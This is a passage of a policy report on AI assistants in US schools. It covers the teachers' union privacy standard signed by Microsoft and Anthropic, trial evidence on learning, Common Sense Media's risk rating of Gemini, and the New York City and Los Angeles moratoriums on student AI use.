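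Graduates can also download their files and store them with another company or on a laptop. This takes more work than transferring them to Google, so many will probably choose Google.

### The academy that the companies fund

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) wants stronger laws and, in the meantime, is using contracts to cover what current laws do not. It negotiated the contracts through the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher training centre in New York City. The AFT founded the academy in July 2025 with its local affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, and with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

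The companies promised $23 million over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million of this, OpenAI $10 million (including $2 million in technical help), and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy offers free training to all 1.8 million AFT members, according to Education International's *United States* (2025). If it reaches its target of 400,000 teachers, the companies will have spent less than $60 per teacher.

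A union that takes money from companies may hesitate to make demands of them. Education blogger Nancy Bailey called the connection "troubling" in a headline that appears in Ground News' *Major US Teachers Union Teams up with AI Giants* (2025).

The union has criticised AI in schools despite the companies' funding. In the summer of 2025 the AFT wanted a "seat at the table" with AI companies, but by May 2026 it was calling for restrictions on student-facing AI, as Sparks (2026) reported. It wanted to ban such tools in elementary schools and keep companion chatbots away from children under 16. The union had published its own safety guidelines in 2024, before the companies funded the academy.

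But the three funders would lose little from a ban in elementary schools, since none offers its assistant to pupils that young through schools. Google, which is not one of the academy's founding partners, could lose more.

The conflict of interest is more serious in enforcement. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), the academy or the AFT decides whether to expel a company that breaks the rules, and that company may be one of the academy's funders. Microsoft's two-year commitment also comes up for renewal in September 2028, when the five-year funding should still be running.

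### The ten principles

Microsoft and the AFT signed the standard on 7 September 2026 and announced it two days later. It is about 30 pages long, and a company has to accept all ten of its principles.

| Principle | Main requirement | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | No use of student or educator data to train or improve AI models | Narrow exception for safety and security |
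| 2. Data minimisation | Collect only what the product needs; no keystroke logging, biometrics or long-term profiles | The district can approve exceptions in writing |
| 3. Customer ownership | No selling data or using it for advertising; the district controls deletion | The company has up to 180 days to delete data |
| 4. Human oversight | Human review of decisions; no companion-style features | A wrong answer alone is not a violation |
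| 5. Accountability | Outside certification, breach notices and remedies | The company gets time to fix violations |
| 6. Security | Encryption and yearly break-in tests by an outside firm | The academy sees the results on request, in confidence |
| 7. Transparency for families | Plain-language guide and answers to common questions | Parents and districts can't enforce this part |
| 8. Equity and accessibility | Equal features for all pupils; an independent study paid for by the company | Only the union side can enforce the study |
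| 9. No feature creep or lock-in | Notice and control of major new features; free data export | No fixed notice period for new features |
| 10. Long-term responsibility | Permanent bans on selling data and training on it | The duty to report breaches may end after two years |

The ban on training covers prompts, uploaded files and the assistant's answers, including data without names and data the company collected before signing. Companies can still use school data to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming, threats of violence and security attacks. If a pupil wrote about suicide, for example, the company could use the message to improve a tool that detects such messages, but not to improve its chatbot's writing.

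Companies can also use "telemetry", technical data about how a product runs, to improve the product if the data can't reasonably identify anyone, but they can't train generative models on it. Sparks warned that AI can sometimes identify people from supposedly anonymous data by combining small clues. Her example combines clues from two teachers' requests and a pupil's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine. An essay is not technical data, so the full ban should cover this use of it. The greater risk is that a company might define telemetry too broadly.

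Companion-style features are those designed to make pupils emotionally dependent, simulate friendship, encourage them to reveal sensitive information or keep them talking longer than the task requires. A study assistant that explains fractions would probably be allowed. A friendly chatbot that asks about a pupil's day is harder to judge, because the ban depends on what the company designed the feature to do.

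### Which products are covered

The standard covers only AI products that companies design and market mainly for education and supply under an agreement with a school or district. It excludes general products for office work, communication and search, even if schools use them. The standard should therefore cover Microsoft's Teach and its Study and Learn Agent, but Microsoft could argue that it does not cover the general Microsoft 365 Copilot. Schools would then have to rely on Microsoft's ordinary terms for Copilot.

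The need for a school agreement matters more for Anthropic, because teachers can sign up for Claude for Teachers on their own. Those accounts have no district agreement, so the standard doesn't appear to cover them. Anthropic's own ban on training still applies, but the district has no contract it can enforce. In an essay republished by NEPC, an education policy centre, Benjamin Riley also objected to requiring teachers to upload proof of employment, and called the product a "privacy intrusion nightmare machine".

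The standard also does not relieve districts of their duties under COPPA. When a company handles data on a school's behalf, the school has to obtain any parental consent the law requires or turn off the product for children whose parents have not given it. Microsoft says this is its arrangement with schools.

### Breaches, audits and remedies

A company must notify a district within 72 hours of discovering or reasonably suspecting a breach. It can report what it knows by then and send updates later. Sparks described the duty to report breaches as permanent, but the standard is inconsistent about how long it lasts after a contract ends. Under Principle 9, the duty lasts as long as the company has the data, but under Principle 10 it ends within two years. A district that adopts the standard would do well to specify the longer period.

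For most of the required audits, an independent firm checks a company's security and privacy systems and issues a certificate. The academy can ask for the reports, but it doesn't do its own inspections. Microsoft signed without one of the certificates, ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, and aims to have it by the end of 2027. Microsoft also negotiated an exemption for two tools that coach students in public speaking, because they have to analyse how a student speaks.

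Once a district has added the protections to its contract, it can end the contract over a serious violation that the company fails to fix, and it can seek damages. The standard sets no fines, though, and the amount a district could recover depends on its existing contract and the law. The district would also have to prove what the company did with the data, which is difficult to see from outside. The company must give the academy a signed statement each year that it has not trained on school data, but only if the academy asks.

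The academy and the AFT can expel a company from the standard and publicly announce the expulsion. They must first give the company time to correct the problem and, if the two sides disagree, discuss it with senior managers. A company can also leave the standard with 60 days' notice. Protections already in a district's contract survive an expulsion, and presumably a voluntary exit too, so a district is safer putting the terms in its own contract than relying on Microsoft's agreement with the union.

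### How a district adopts the standard

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of what districts need to do to get the protections. Its president, Brad Smith, said they would apply to every district Microsoft works with from 1 November, whether or not the district acted, Gioino reported. But under the standard, a company only has to offer the protections to districts that ask for them. Districts can add them to new or existing agreements without renegotiating or renewing those agreements, according to Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*.

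A district that relies on Smith's description may think it already has rights it can enforce. It would be safer to ask Microsoft for the terms in writing and check which products they cover.

Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft Elevate, said about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the terms, Keierleber reported on 2 December in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. That is about one in 500 of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States, and those districts had not necessarily signed. But the terms had been available for only a month, and some districts may believe they don't need to do anything.

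Anthropic signed in November. Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) reports that the agreement took effect on 10 November. The standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing district agreements for Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which drew on the union's announcement. Anthropic's copy of the standard, also from the National Academy for AI Instruction, has the same wording about districts making a request, so Anthropic seems to have gone further than it had to by applying the standard automatically.

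This was easier for Anthropic than for Microsoft, because Anthropic had offered district accounts for less than three months and didn't have decades of older school contracts to amend. The AFT (2026) nevertheless said the agreement made the standard enforceable in thousands of schools.

### OpenAI and Google

In September OpenAI called the standard an "important milestone" and said it looked forward to finalising its own agreement (Gecker, 2026, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*). By early December only Microsoft and Anthropic had joined. An agreement with OpenAI would help staff whose districts use ChatGPT for Teachers, but not most pupils who use ChatGPT, because they have personal accounts.

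AFT president Randi Weingarten said she had contacted Google before announcing the standard, hoping it would sign. Google did not tell Gecker whether it planned to offer similar protections. It may see little need for them because its education terms already limit how it uses pupils' data. But signing would also commit it to outside certification, an independent study and rules on how it introduces new features.

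### What the critics say

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three who campaigned for New York City's pause on AI, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it did not address parents' worries about learning and well-being, Keierleber reported. That is too harsh on its privacy terms, which give districts contractual rights they may not have had before. But the standard does little about learning, since a chatbot could comply with all ten principles and still write a pupil's essay.

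Josh Golin of Fairplay praised the safety provisions but told Gecker that schools might take good privacy practices as a reason to use the product. In his view, the agreement avoids the question of whether AI belongs in classrooms, and at what age. The teachers' unions don't treat the agreement as an endorsement, though a busy school board might read only the announcement and take it as one. Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers, supports both the standard and New York's pause.

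Golin also said the standard will work only if all AI companies sign, including the big ones, and noted that schools use thousands of AI products from smaller firms. In Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*, Fairplay praised the unions' work but criticised the lack of government action.

Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, told Keierleber that this was far from the first industry-led effort. The best-known earlier one, the Student Privacy Pledge, dates from 2014 and attracted more than 400 companies, according to EdSurge (2025). Its organisers were a think tank, the Future of Privacy Forum, and a trade group, the Software and Information Industry Association. Microsoft announced its support in October 2014.

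The pledge was voluntary, but a company that publicly signed it and then broke it could face action for deceiving customers. The organisers rarely used their own power to remove companies. They first did so in 2022, removing the school software firm Illuminate Education after it suffered a data breach, according to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022). They also referred the company to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*.

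Ferrari (2021), writing for the digital rights group EFF, argued that loopholes in the Student Privacy Pledge gave schools and families "false assurance". The organisers retired the pledge in April 2025, citing changes in technology and policy (Future of Privacy Forum, *Student Privacy Pledge*).

The AFT standard is stronger than the pledge in one important respect, because a district that adopts it can enforce the terms without waiting for a regulator. But the district has to notice a violation and be willing to pay lawyers. Small districts are the least able to do this and also have the least power to negotiate their own privacy terms. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, hopes the standard will take some of the pressure to negotiate off individual districts.

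### Privacy terms as a way to compete with Google

Their agreements with the teachers' union give Microsoft and Anthropic something to offer districts that Google has not yet matched. Microsoft announced its agreement a month after Google switched on the Gemini tab, and Anthropic signed a week after Google announced its new rule for Search. The timing helped both companies, but they had been negotiating with the union before these disputes, so they didn't sign just to exploit them.

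The standard would probably not have prevented either dispute. It requires companies to notify schools before switching on major new features and to let administrators turn them off. Google did both in August, though it notified administrators of the tab only six days ahead. A checklist at the end of the standard mentions "required 30-day notices", but the principle on new features sets no such period. The standard also excludes search products, so Google could sign it and keep its November policy.

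The section on lock-in could matter more to competition. It bars companies from making it much harder or more expensive for a district to move its data or services to another provider. If Google accepted this, Microsoft and Anthropic would find it easier to win over its customers. The rule also works against Microsoft, because schools that dislike its plans to end free email could move their data elsewhere more easily.

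Better privacy terms alone are unlikely to make a district replace its Chromebooks and retrain its teachers. They will probably matter more when a district adds a tool, such as a lesson planner for teachers, or reviews its existing contracts. Gecker reported that New York City and Los Angeles both plan to audit their education technology contracts with a focus on data privacy. Together, the two have more bargaining power with Google than hundreds of small districts would.

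Google has changed its mind about a privacy commitment before. It was not among the first companies to sign the Student Privacy Pledge in 2014, but it joined in January 2015, soon after the White House endorsed the pledge. If Google also signs the AFT standard, Microsoft and Anthropic will lose an advantage, but pupils at many more schools could benefit.

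## Evidence on learning and on children's safety

Few careful trials have tested whether AI assistants help pupils learn. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review from March, found only 20 studies strong enough to show cause and effect. An update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues in November found 52. Of these, 42 looked at tools for students, but only five of those 42 took place in American schools. Many of the others tested university students.

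Walker and colleagues conclude that students are more likely to learn from AI when they use it to understand new material than when they have it produce work for them. But neither use helps consistently, and nobody has yet shown whether any gains last. The team may have missed some studies because it used Google's Gemini for the first sort of most of the papers, but researchers checked every study the team included.

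### The main school trials

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which pupils or classes use the assistant, so the groups should be similar at the start. Researchers often report the results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| Trial | Pupils | Comparison group | Main result | Who ran it |
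|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LearnLM, UK | 165, aged 13–15 | Human tutors, or written hints | 66.2% solved the first problem on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after hints | Google and Eedi |
| Gemini's Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | 1,423, aged 13–15 | Usual maths lessons | Maths scores up 0.26 SD | Google and Fab AI |
| Microsoft Copilot, Nigeria | 759, typically 15 | No extra lessons | English scores up 0.24 SD | World Bank, with Mastercard Foundation money |
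| Chatbot and note-taking, England | 405, aged 14–15 | Notes, with or without the chatbot | Chatbot alone gave the worst results | Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research |
| GPT-4, Türkiye | About 1,000 in high school | No AI | Exam scores 17% lower with an unrestricted chatbot | University researchers |

### Better practice, worse exams

The Turkish trial, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known warning about chatbots in schools. Students had four 90-minute maths practice sessions during a semester. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that withheld the answer and gave hints based on teachers' guidance, and some had no AI. Those with the ordinary chatbot got better marks in practice but did worse than the group without AI in a later exam, which everyone took without AI. The version with hints largely prevented this drop,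 but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

A likely explanation is that the chatbot did the work that students learn from. A student stuck on an equation normally has to recognise the type of problem, choose a method and find any mistakes, but with an unrestricted chatbot the student can copy a correct solution instead. Because the practice mark is good, the lack of learning is hard to notice until the exam.

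Something similar may be happening outside trials. Walker and colleagues describe a study of 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a maths practice platform, covering American students from fifth grade through college. The researchers compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with problems that relied on graphs. After ChatGPT came out, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the problems that were easy to paste. On supervised questions that tested what students remembered, the odds of a correct answer to such problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who used to get 75% of them right would now get about 69%. The researchers could not tell who had used a chatbot, so another cause is possible, but the pattern fits the Turkish result.

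The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, came to a similar view in its 2026 Digital Education Outlook. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD found that students often produce stronger work with AI, but that these gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when students lose access to it.

Pupils who use a chatbot may not notice that they are learning less. In the English trial, pupils studied two passages and took a test three days later. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues) reports that taking notes, with or without the chatbot, led to better understanding and memory than using the chatbot alone. Yet most pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more. So when companies compete for students' loyalty, the product pupils like best may not be the one that teaches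 them most.

The trial had no group that only read the passages, so it cannot show whether using the chatbot was worse than reading alone. It also used GPT-3.5, a much older model than those in today's assistants. Eight of the study's twelve authors worked for Microsoft Research, but the result did not help promote Microsoft's own chatbot.

### Google's trials of guided tutoring

Google designed Guided Learning to avoid this problem. Its first school trial tested LearnLM, the model behind that feature, on the maths platform Eedi. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports on the trial, which ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. When pupils got a question wrong, 91 received a written hint and 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human tutor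 checking it.

LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. It drafted a message to help the pupil find the mistake, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later check found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

Right after getting help, 93.0% of pupils with LearnLM corrected their mistake, compared with 91.2% of those with a human tutor and 65.4% of those given a hint. On the next topic, LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial therefore supports the claim that LearnLM with a tutor checking it was about as good as a human tutor, but is weaker evidence that it was better.

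A pupil using Gemini at home has no qualified teacher approving each message, and the tutors' edits suggest what might go wrong. Their most common reason for changing a draft, in 44.3% of edits, was that LearnLM paced the conversation badly, often by asking more questions when the pupil had had enough. One tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest; at home, such a pupil could switch to ordinary Gemini.

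The Sierra Leone trial is closer to how schools would use the product. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, reports on 48 maths classes, 24 of which used Guided Learning in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on goals their teacher had set, and the class discussed the work. Pupils who were already better at maths gained more.

The researchers registered their plan before the trial, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results afterwards. About a fifth of the 1,763 pupils who enrolled are missing from the main analysis, but dropout was unrelated to whether a class used Gemini, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of trials. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since a difference this large would appear only about 3% of the time if Guided Learning had no effect. But all the pupils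 came from 12 schools in one district (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* presents the trial as evidence of AI's "positive profound effect" on learning. On a sales page, Google says that pupils who used Guided Learning for at least 12 hours moved from the 50th percentile to the 64th. The average gain across all pupils in the Gemini classes was smaller, from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The smaller figure is more useful to a school choosing software, because some of its pupils will also use Gemini less than planned.

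Google also has a promising result from a much smaller American trial. Fifty-eight high school students studied neuroscience with either an ordinary digital textbook or Learn Your Way, an experimental Google tool that adapts textbook chapters and adds quizzes and feedback. Walker and colleagues report that the Learn Your Way group scored higher both immediately afterward and three to seven days later. The trial did not test the tool's features separately, so the quizzes may have helped more than the AI's rewriting.

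### Copilot in Nigeria

Microsoft's Copilot did well in a trial that the company did not pay for. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Students volunteered, and places were assigned by lottery.

Students in the programme could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab, where they worked in pairs. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that asked Copilot to act as a tutor, then kept them on task. The programme also raised scores on the schools' own end-of-year English exam by 0.21 standard deviations. This is the more convincing result, because the researchers did not write that exam and it covered the whole year's work.

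But the comparison group got no extra lessons, while students in the programme had up to 18 additional hours of English with a teacher in the room. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of Copilot from the effect of more study. The researchers doubt that extra time explains all of the gain, since tutoring in large groups usually has little effect. They suggest a future trial with another group that teachers tutor without the technology.

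Many students also dropped out, and only about 64% of those with a place and 50% of the comparison group took the final test. The programme would look better than it was if its weaker students were especially likely to miss the test. The researchers adjusted for this in two ways and still found a benefit. The result depended heavily on one large school. Without that school, the effect on the overall test, which also covered AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 SD to 0.16 SD.

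De Simone and colleagues calculate that six weeks of the programme produced as much learning as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is high partly because, by the same calculation, Nigerian pupils normally gain only about 0.16 standard deviations in a year. The same caution applies to Google's claim that heavier users in Sierra Leone gained "roughly 1.8 to 2.5 years" of learning. In an American district, the same improvement in test scores would equal far less than two years of learning.

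### Do guided modes solve the problem?

Guided AI tools have not always helped students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of many trials, describes one in which guided use raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use made almost no difference. In another trial, neither guided nor unguided AI improved exam results, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

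The largest trial in American schools, by Walker and colleagues, also found that AI took time away from practice. In the trial, 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 used a maths program either with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, so they answered fewer questions, and they did no better overall on a later test. The tutor did help with one of the practised questions when the program made pupils get three answers right in a row before moving on.

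Withholding the answer can hinder learning. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. A student who cannot see why an answer is wrong may learn more from a clear explanation than from another question. Among 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9, adding study prompts to a chatbot did not significantly change how much they learned.

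In a trial with 90 tenth graders in Taiwan, students who used ChatGPT's Study Mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates or no help. Each group had only about 30 students, so the trial needs repeating.

These trials differ in age, subject and length, so it is hard to know why the results conflict. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether a tool asks questions. The Turkish tutor had guidance from teachers, and LearnLM had an explanation of each pupil's likely mistake. When a pupil types a homework problem into Guided Learning, Gemini usually has neither. The Gemini tab in Classroom can supply the worksheet and the teacher's instructions, which may help, but Gemini would still have to identify what the pupil has misunderstood.

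Pupils can also leave a guided mode, but the students in the Turkish trial had to use the version researchers gave them. Google's planned restrictions on school accounts won't stop a pupil from opening another chatbot. A more useful trial would give pupils both guided and unguided modes for a term, record which one they chose for homework, and test them without AI. None of the trials in the table did this.

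### Claude and other tools for teachers

No published trial appears to have tested Claude with school pupils, and none of the 52 studies in the Stanford review names it as the tool used. The closest evidence comes from *LLMs as Academic Reading Companions* (2024), an exploratory position paper that reported early signs of better reading comprehension and engagement with Claude than with ordinary independent study. The paper called for more research, and it does not show how Claude would affect school pupils' learning.

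Anthropic bars minors from Claude, so a trial of Claude in schools would have to measure how teachers' use of it affects pupils. Walker and colleagues ran such a trial in Türkiye with a different assistant. They gave a GPT-4o chatbot to some of 193 teachers for a semester and followed 2,816 of the teachers' pupils in grades 5 to 12. They report that pupils whose teachers had the chatbot became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told the pupils that their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting below-average results.

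The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce teaching materials, which they edited little. That may be why pupils lost motivation, but the trial did not test this. The trial does support the worry that weaker or newer teachers could rely on AI too much. The finding is relevant to Claude for Teachers, ChatGPT for Teachers and Microsoft's Teach because all three can produce a complete lesson that a busy teacher might hardly edit.

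More specific help has had better results. Another trial compared tutors with and without Tutor CoPilot, a university research tool, unrelated to Microsoft's product, that suggested what to say next. It involved 900 tutors of American pupils, many of them working online. Pupils were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master a topic when their tutors had the tool, and the gains were largest for those whose tutors were less experienced or had lower ratings. A tutor who reads a suggestion mid-conversation still has to decide whether it suits the child, while a teacher who downloads a finished worksheet can skip that step.

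### How much time teachers save

The best measurement of time saved comes from a trial in England with 259 science teachers at 68 schools. Some used ChatGPT, with the help of a guide, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, while others prepared them without AI. Walker and colleagues found that teachers with ChatGPT saved an average of 25 minutes a week, or 31%, and found no drop in the quality of their lesson plans.

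Those percentages imply that preparation took about 81 minutes a week without ChatGPT and 56 minutes with it. Saving 25 minutes a week adds up to 15 hours over a 36-week school year. The trial covered only these science lessons, so a teacher who also used AI for other classes, emails and reports might save more.

Google's maximum of ten hours a week in Northern Ireland is 24 times the English figure of 25 minutes, but the English figure is an average for a single task.

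Reported time savings are usually teachers' own estimates. Teachers have to guess how long the work would have taken without the AI tool, and they may forget the time they spent correcting its mistakes. Those who volunteer for a pilot may also be unusually keen on the technology. A comparison group avoids much of this guesswork, because researchers can see how long similar teachers take without the tool. To check Google's claim properly, Northern Ireland would need to give Gemini to some teachers a few months before others and compare the hours both groups worked.

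When teaching assistants at an American university got AI suggestions, they gave students nearly twice as much feedback in the same amount of time, and the feedback was better. Their students improved their essays more when revising them, but did not score significantly higher on a later test.

### Why Common Sense Media rated Gemini "High Risk"

No school would run a trial to see whether a chatbot gives distressed children bad advice, so safety has to be tested differently. Common Sense Media's testers used the school version of Gemini themselves, including on accounts for under-18s. They asked about schoolwork, sex, drugs and 13 mental health topics, in short and long conversations, and tried the features for teachers. The organisation's *AI Risk Assessment* (9 January 2026) then rated the product against eight principles.

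Gemini was rated "High Risk" overall. It was rated "High Risk" in five areas, including effectiveness and children's safety, and "Moderate Risk" on fairness and human connection. It was rated "Low Risk" on the use of data because of Google's privacy terms for schools.

The assessment's main criticism about age is that Gemini gives everyone under 18 the same answers. For example, a sixth grader and a high school senior who ask about alcohol get the same response. Testers found that Gemini wrote at an eleventh-grade reading level on average, which is too hard for most pupils.

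Gemini could recognise some clear signs of a mental health crisis in a short chat, but it did worse when a tester mentioned symptoms gradually, as a real teenager might. In one conversation it correctly raised a concern about delusions, then dropped it when the tester wrote that there was nothing wrong. It also described symptoms of ADHD as a "superpower". In another example, it responded properly to a statement about self-harm but listed poisonous household chemicals in its next message.

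Administrators can't turn off these conversations while leaving the rest of Gemini on. They can search pupils' chats later in Google Vault, but Common Sense Media found little sign that Gemini would alert school staff during a worrying conversation. Teachers can't read the chats unless they are also administrators.

The testers also found that Guided Learning would write whole essays and complete uploaded worksheets, so pupils could sometimes get their work done for them without leaving the mode. Google's plan to make Guided Learning the standard mode will help only if the company has fixed this.

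The assessment found that Gemini consistently told pupils that it was a computer, refused romantic role-play and ended some unsafe conversations, and that it was generally accurate on basic maths and science. But these strengths would not protect a pupil who got bad advice about a mental health problem.

The assessment doesn't show how often pupils encounter these failures. The testers were looking for problems, and they gave no failure rates for most of their tests. Even rare failures matter when a company offers a product to millions of children, but a district would need the rates to compare Gemini with its rivals or with an ordinary web search.

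Common Sense Media's *Gemini K-12* recommends that Google let administrators turn off mental health support, adjust answers to pupils' ages and add ways to keep pupils working in Guided Learning. It advises schools to consider giving Gemini to teachers first. Seven months after the assessment, Google instead extended the Classroom tab to pupils of all ages, though its November plan addresses part of the advice about Guided Learning. Common Sense Media published no reply from Google with the assessment.

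Google's AI features in Search got a worse rating, "Unacceptable Risk". Torney reports that the features completed all 180 homework assignments that testers gave them and failed in all five categories of severe harm, for example by missing signs of suicide risk. This makes the argument over Search more important, because a district that refuses Gemini but keeps Google Search will still give pupils AI that did worse than Gemini in these tests.

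Ratings of the rivals are harder to compare. By September 2025 Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a moderate risk and Claude a minimal one. Those ratings cover the ordinary products and are more than a year old, so they don't apply to ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI on guidance for families since 2024, which may be a conflict of interest when it rates OpenAI and its competitors.

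### How little is known about younger children

Very little of this research involved children under 13, although Google offers Gemini to pupils of any age whose schools allow it. Pupils in the Sierra Leone trial were to be 13 to 15, according to its plan in the AEA RCT Registry, and the British LearnLM trial covered the same ages. The pupils in Nigeria, England and the Turkish chatbot trial were mostly 14 or older.

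The best results for younger pupils come from Coursemojo, a specialised reading and writing program that asks pupils questions and gives them feedback during English lessons. Two American studies covered 4,816 sixth graders, most of whom would have been 11 or 12. Walker and colleagues report that pupils who used the program scored about eight points higher on one state's test and 10.5 points higher on another's. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, so schools that chose Coursemojo may have differed in other ways. In the second study, pupils who used it did no better on a separate national test.

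The large American maths trial also included sixth graders, and its AI tutor did not improve their learning overall. A smaller trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* had 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 write programs with OpenAI's Codex. None of the student trials in the Stanford review describes giving an AI tool to children below sixth grade, so a principal deciding whether to let second graders use Gemini has almost no direct evidence.

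Results from teenagers may not apply to younger children. A seven-year-old is still learning to read and would struggle with text written for eleventh graders. Younger children also know less, so they are less likely to notice a wrong answer. But an assistant that reads aloud and waits as long as needed might help a young child more than a teenager. Nobody has tested Gemini well enough with children that young to know.

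Common Sense Media recommends no AI for children aged 5 and under and direct supervision for those aged 6 to 12. Direct supervision is difficult in an ordinary classroom, where one teacher may have 25 children on separate laptops and cannot watch every conversation. Supervision would be easier if pupils worked in pairs on a task the teacher had set, as they did in Sierra Leone, though the pupils there were several years older.

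## Bans, moratoriums and the parents' lawsuit

On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils through eighth grade, saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI helps children in elementary or middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). His claim is about right for the youngest pupils, but the Coursemojo studies found some gains among sixth graders.

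Officials in Los Angeles announced a broader ban the same day. The two districts are the largest in the country, and their bans cover almost a million pupils.

### What New York City banned

In March the city had proposed much looser guidelines. The draft sorted AI use by risk, like a traffic light, and put almost everything students might do in the "yellow" category, which left the decision to individual teachers, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. After an intense backlash, schools chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

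The new policy bans any software in which pupils would use generative AI themselves, from 2-K (the city's programme for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

High school students may use generative AI only in teacher-supervised career courses that need it or in one of five pilots, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The pilots use Quill for reading and writing and Edia for maths. The other three use Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools for various subjects. Students get 15 minutes a week with Quill and 20 with Edia, and they can't use Edia for homework. The city capped the pilots at 50,000 students. None of the five tools is Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude,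 so students have no approved way to use those assistants in an ordinary eleventh-grade history class.

The policy exempts assistive technology that a pupil with a disability needs under a formal support plan. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English can also keep using other tools they need. The policy bans companion chatbots in every grade.

Teachers can still plan lessons and do paperwork with AI if the tool has passed the city's privacy and security review. They can't use it to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide which pupils move up a grade.

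### What Los Angeles banned

Los Angeles Unified told K-12 Dive by email that it had restricted generative AI for all students in the 2026–27 school year. Before that, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools once they had finished lessons on digital citizenship, while younger students were not allowed to use them.

Senior administrators imposed the moratorium without a school board vote. They saw it as in the spirit of the board's June decision to limit screen time, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Board members learned of the moratorium at the first meeting of their new AI committee. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale) reports that parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to edit their speeches at the podium.

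| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 2-K through eighth, with limited use in high school | All |
| Pupils | Nearly 600,000 | About 378,000 |
| What the ban covers | Software with generative AI for students | AI tools on district devices, and on other devices when a student signs in to a district profile |
| Student use still allowed | Career courses and five pilots, in high school only | None reported |
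| Exceptions | Assistive technology; other necessary tools for pupils with disabilities and English learners | None reported |
| Teachers | Planning and paperwork, but no grading | Can use AI on district devices |
| Length | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Next step | Advisory report in April 2027 | Committee recommendations by the end of the school year |

Los Angeles still has to provide any technology that a disabled pupil's support plan requires, because federal law overrides a local ban. An English learner who relies on a translation app has no such guarantee.

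### The contract audits

Both districts also plan to audit their education technology contracts. New York will review every tool its schools use and bar those that are not "mission-critical to learning". The reviewers are supposed to consider safety, ethics and evidence that a tool helps pupils learn. But the city currently reviews tools only for privacy and security, and is still building the capacity to judge the rest.

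The Los Angeles audit began with a screen time resolution that the school board passed unanimously in April. The resolution called for a report on all classroom technology contracts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*.

The outcome for Google depends largely on whether reviewers judge a whole package or each feature in it. In a school that sets all its work in Google Classroom, reviewers would probably accept Classroom as mission-critical but might not accept the Gemini tab inside it.

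### Chicago's pledge and the state bills

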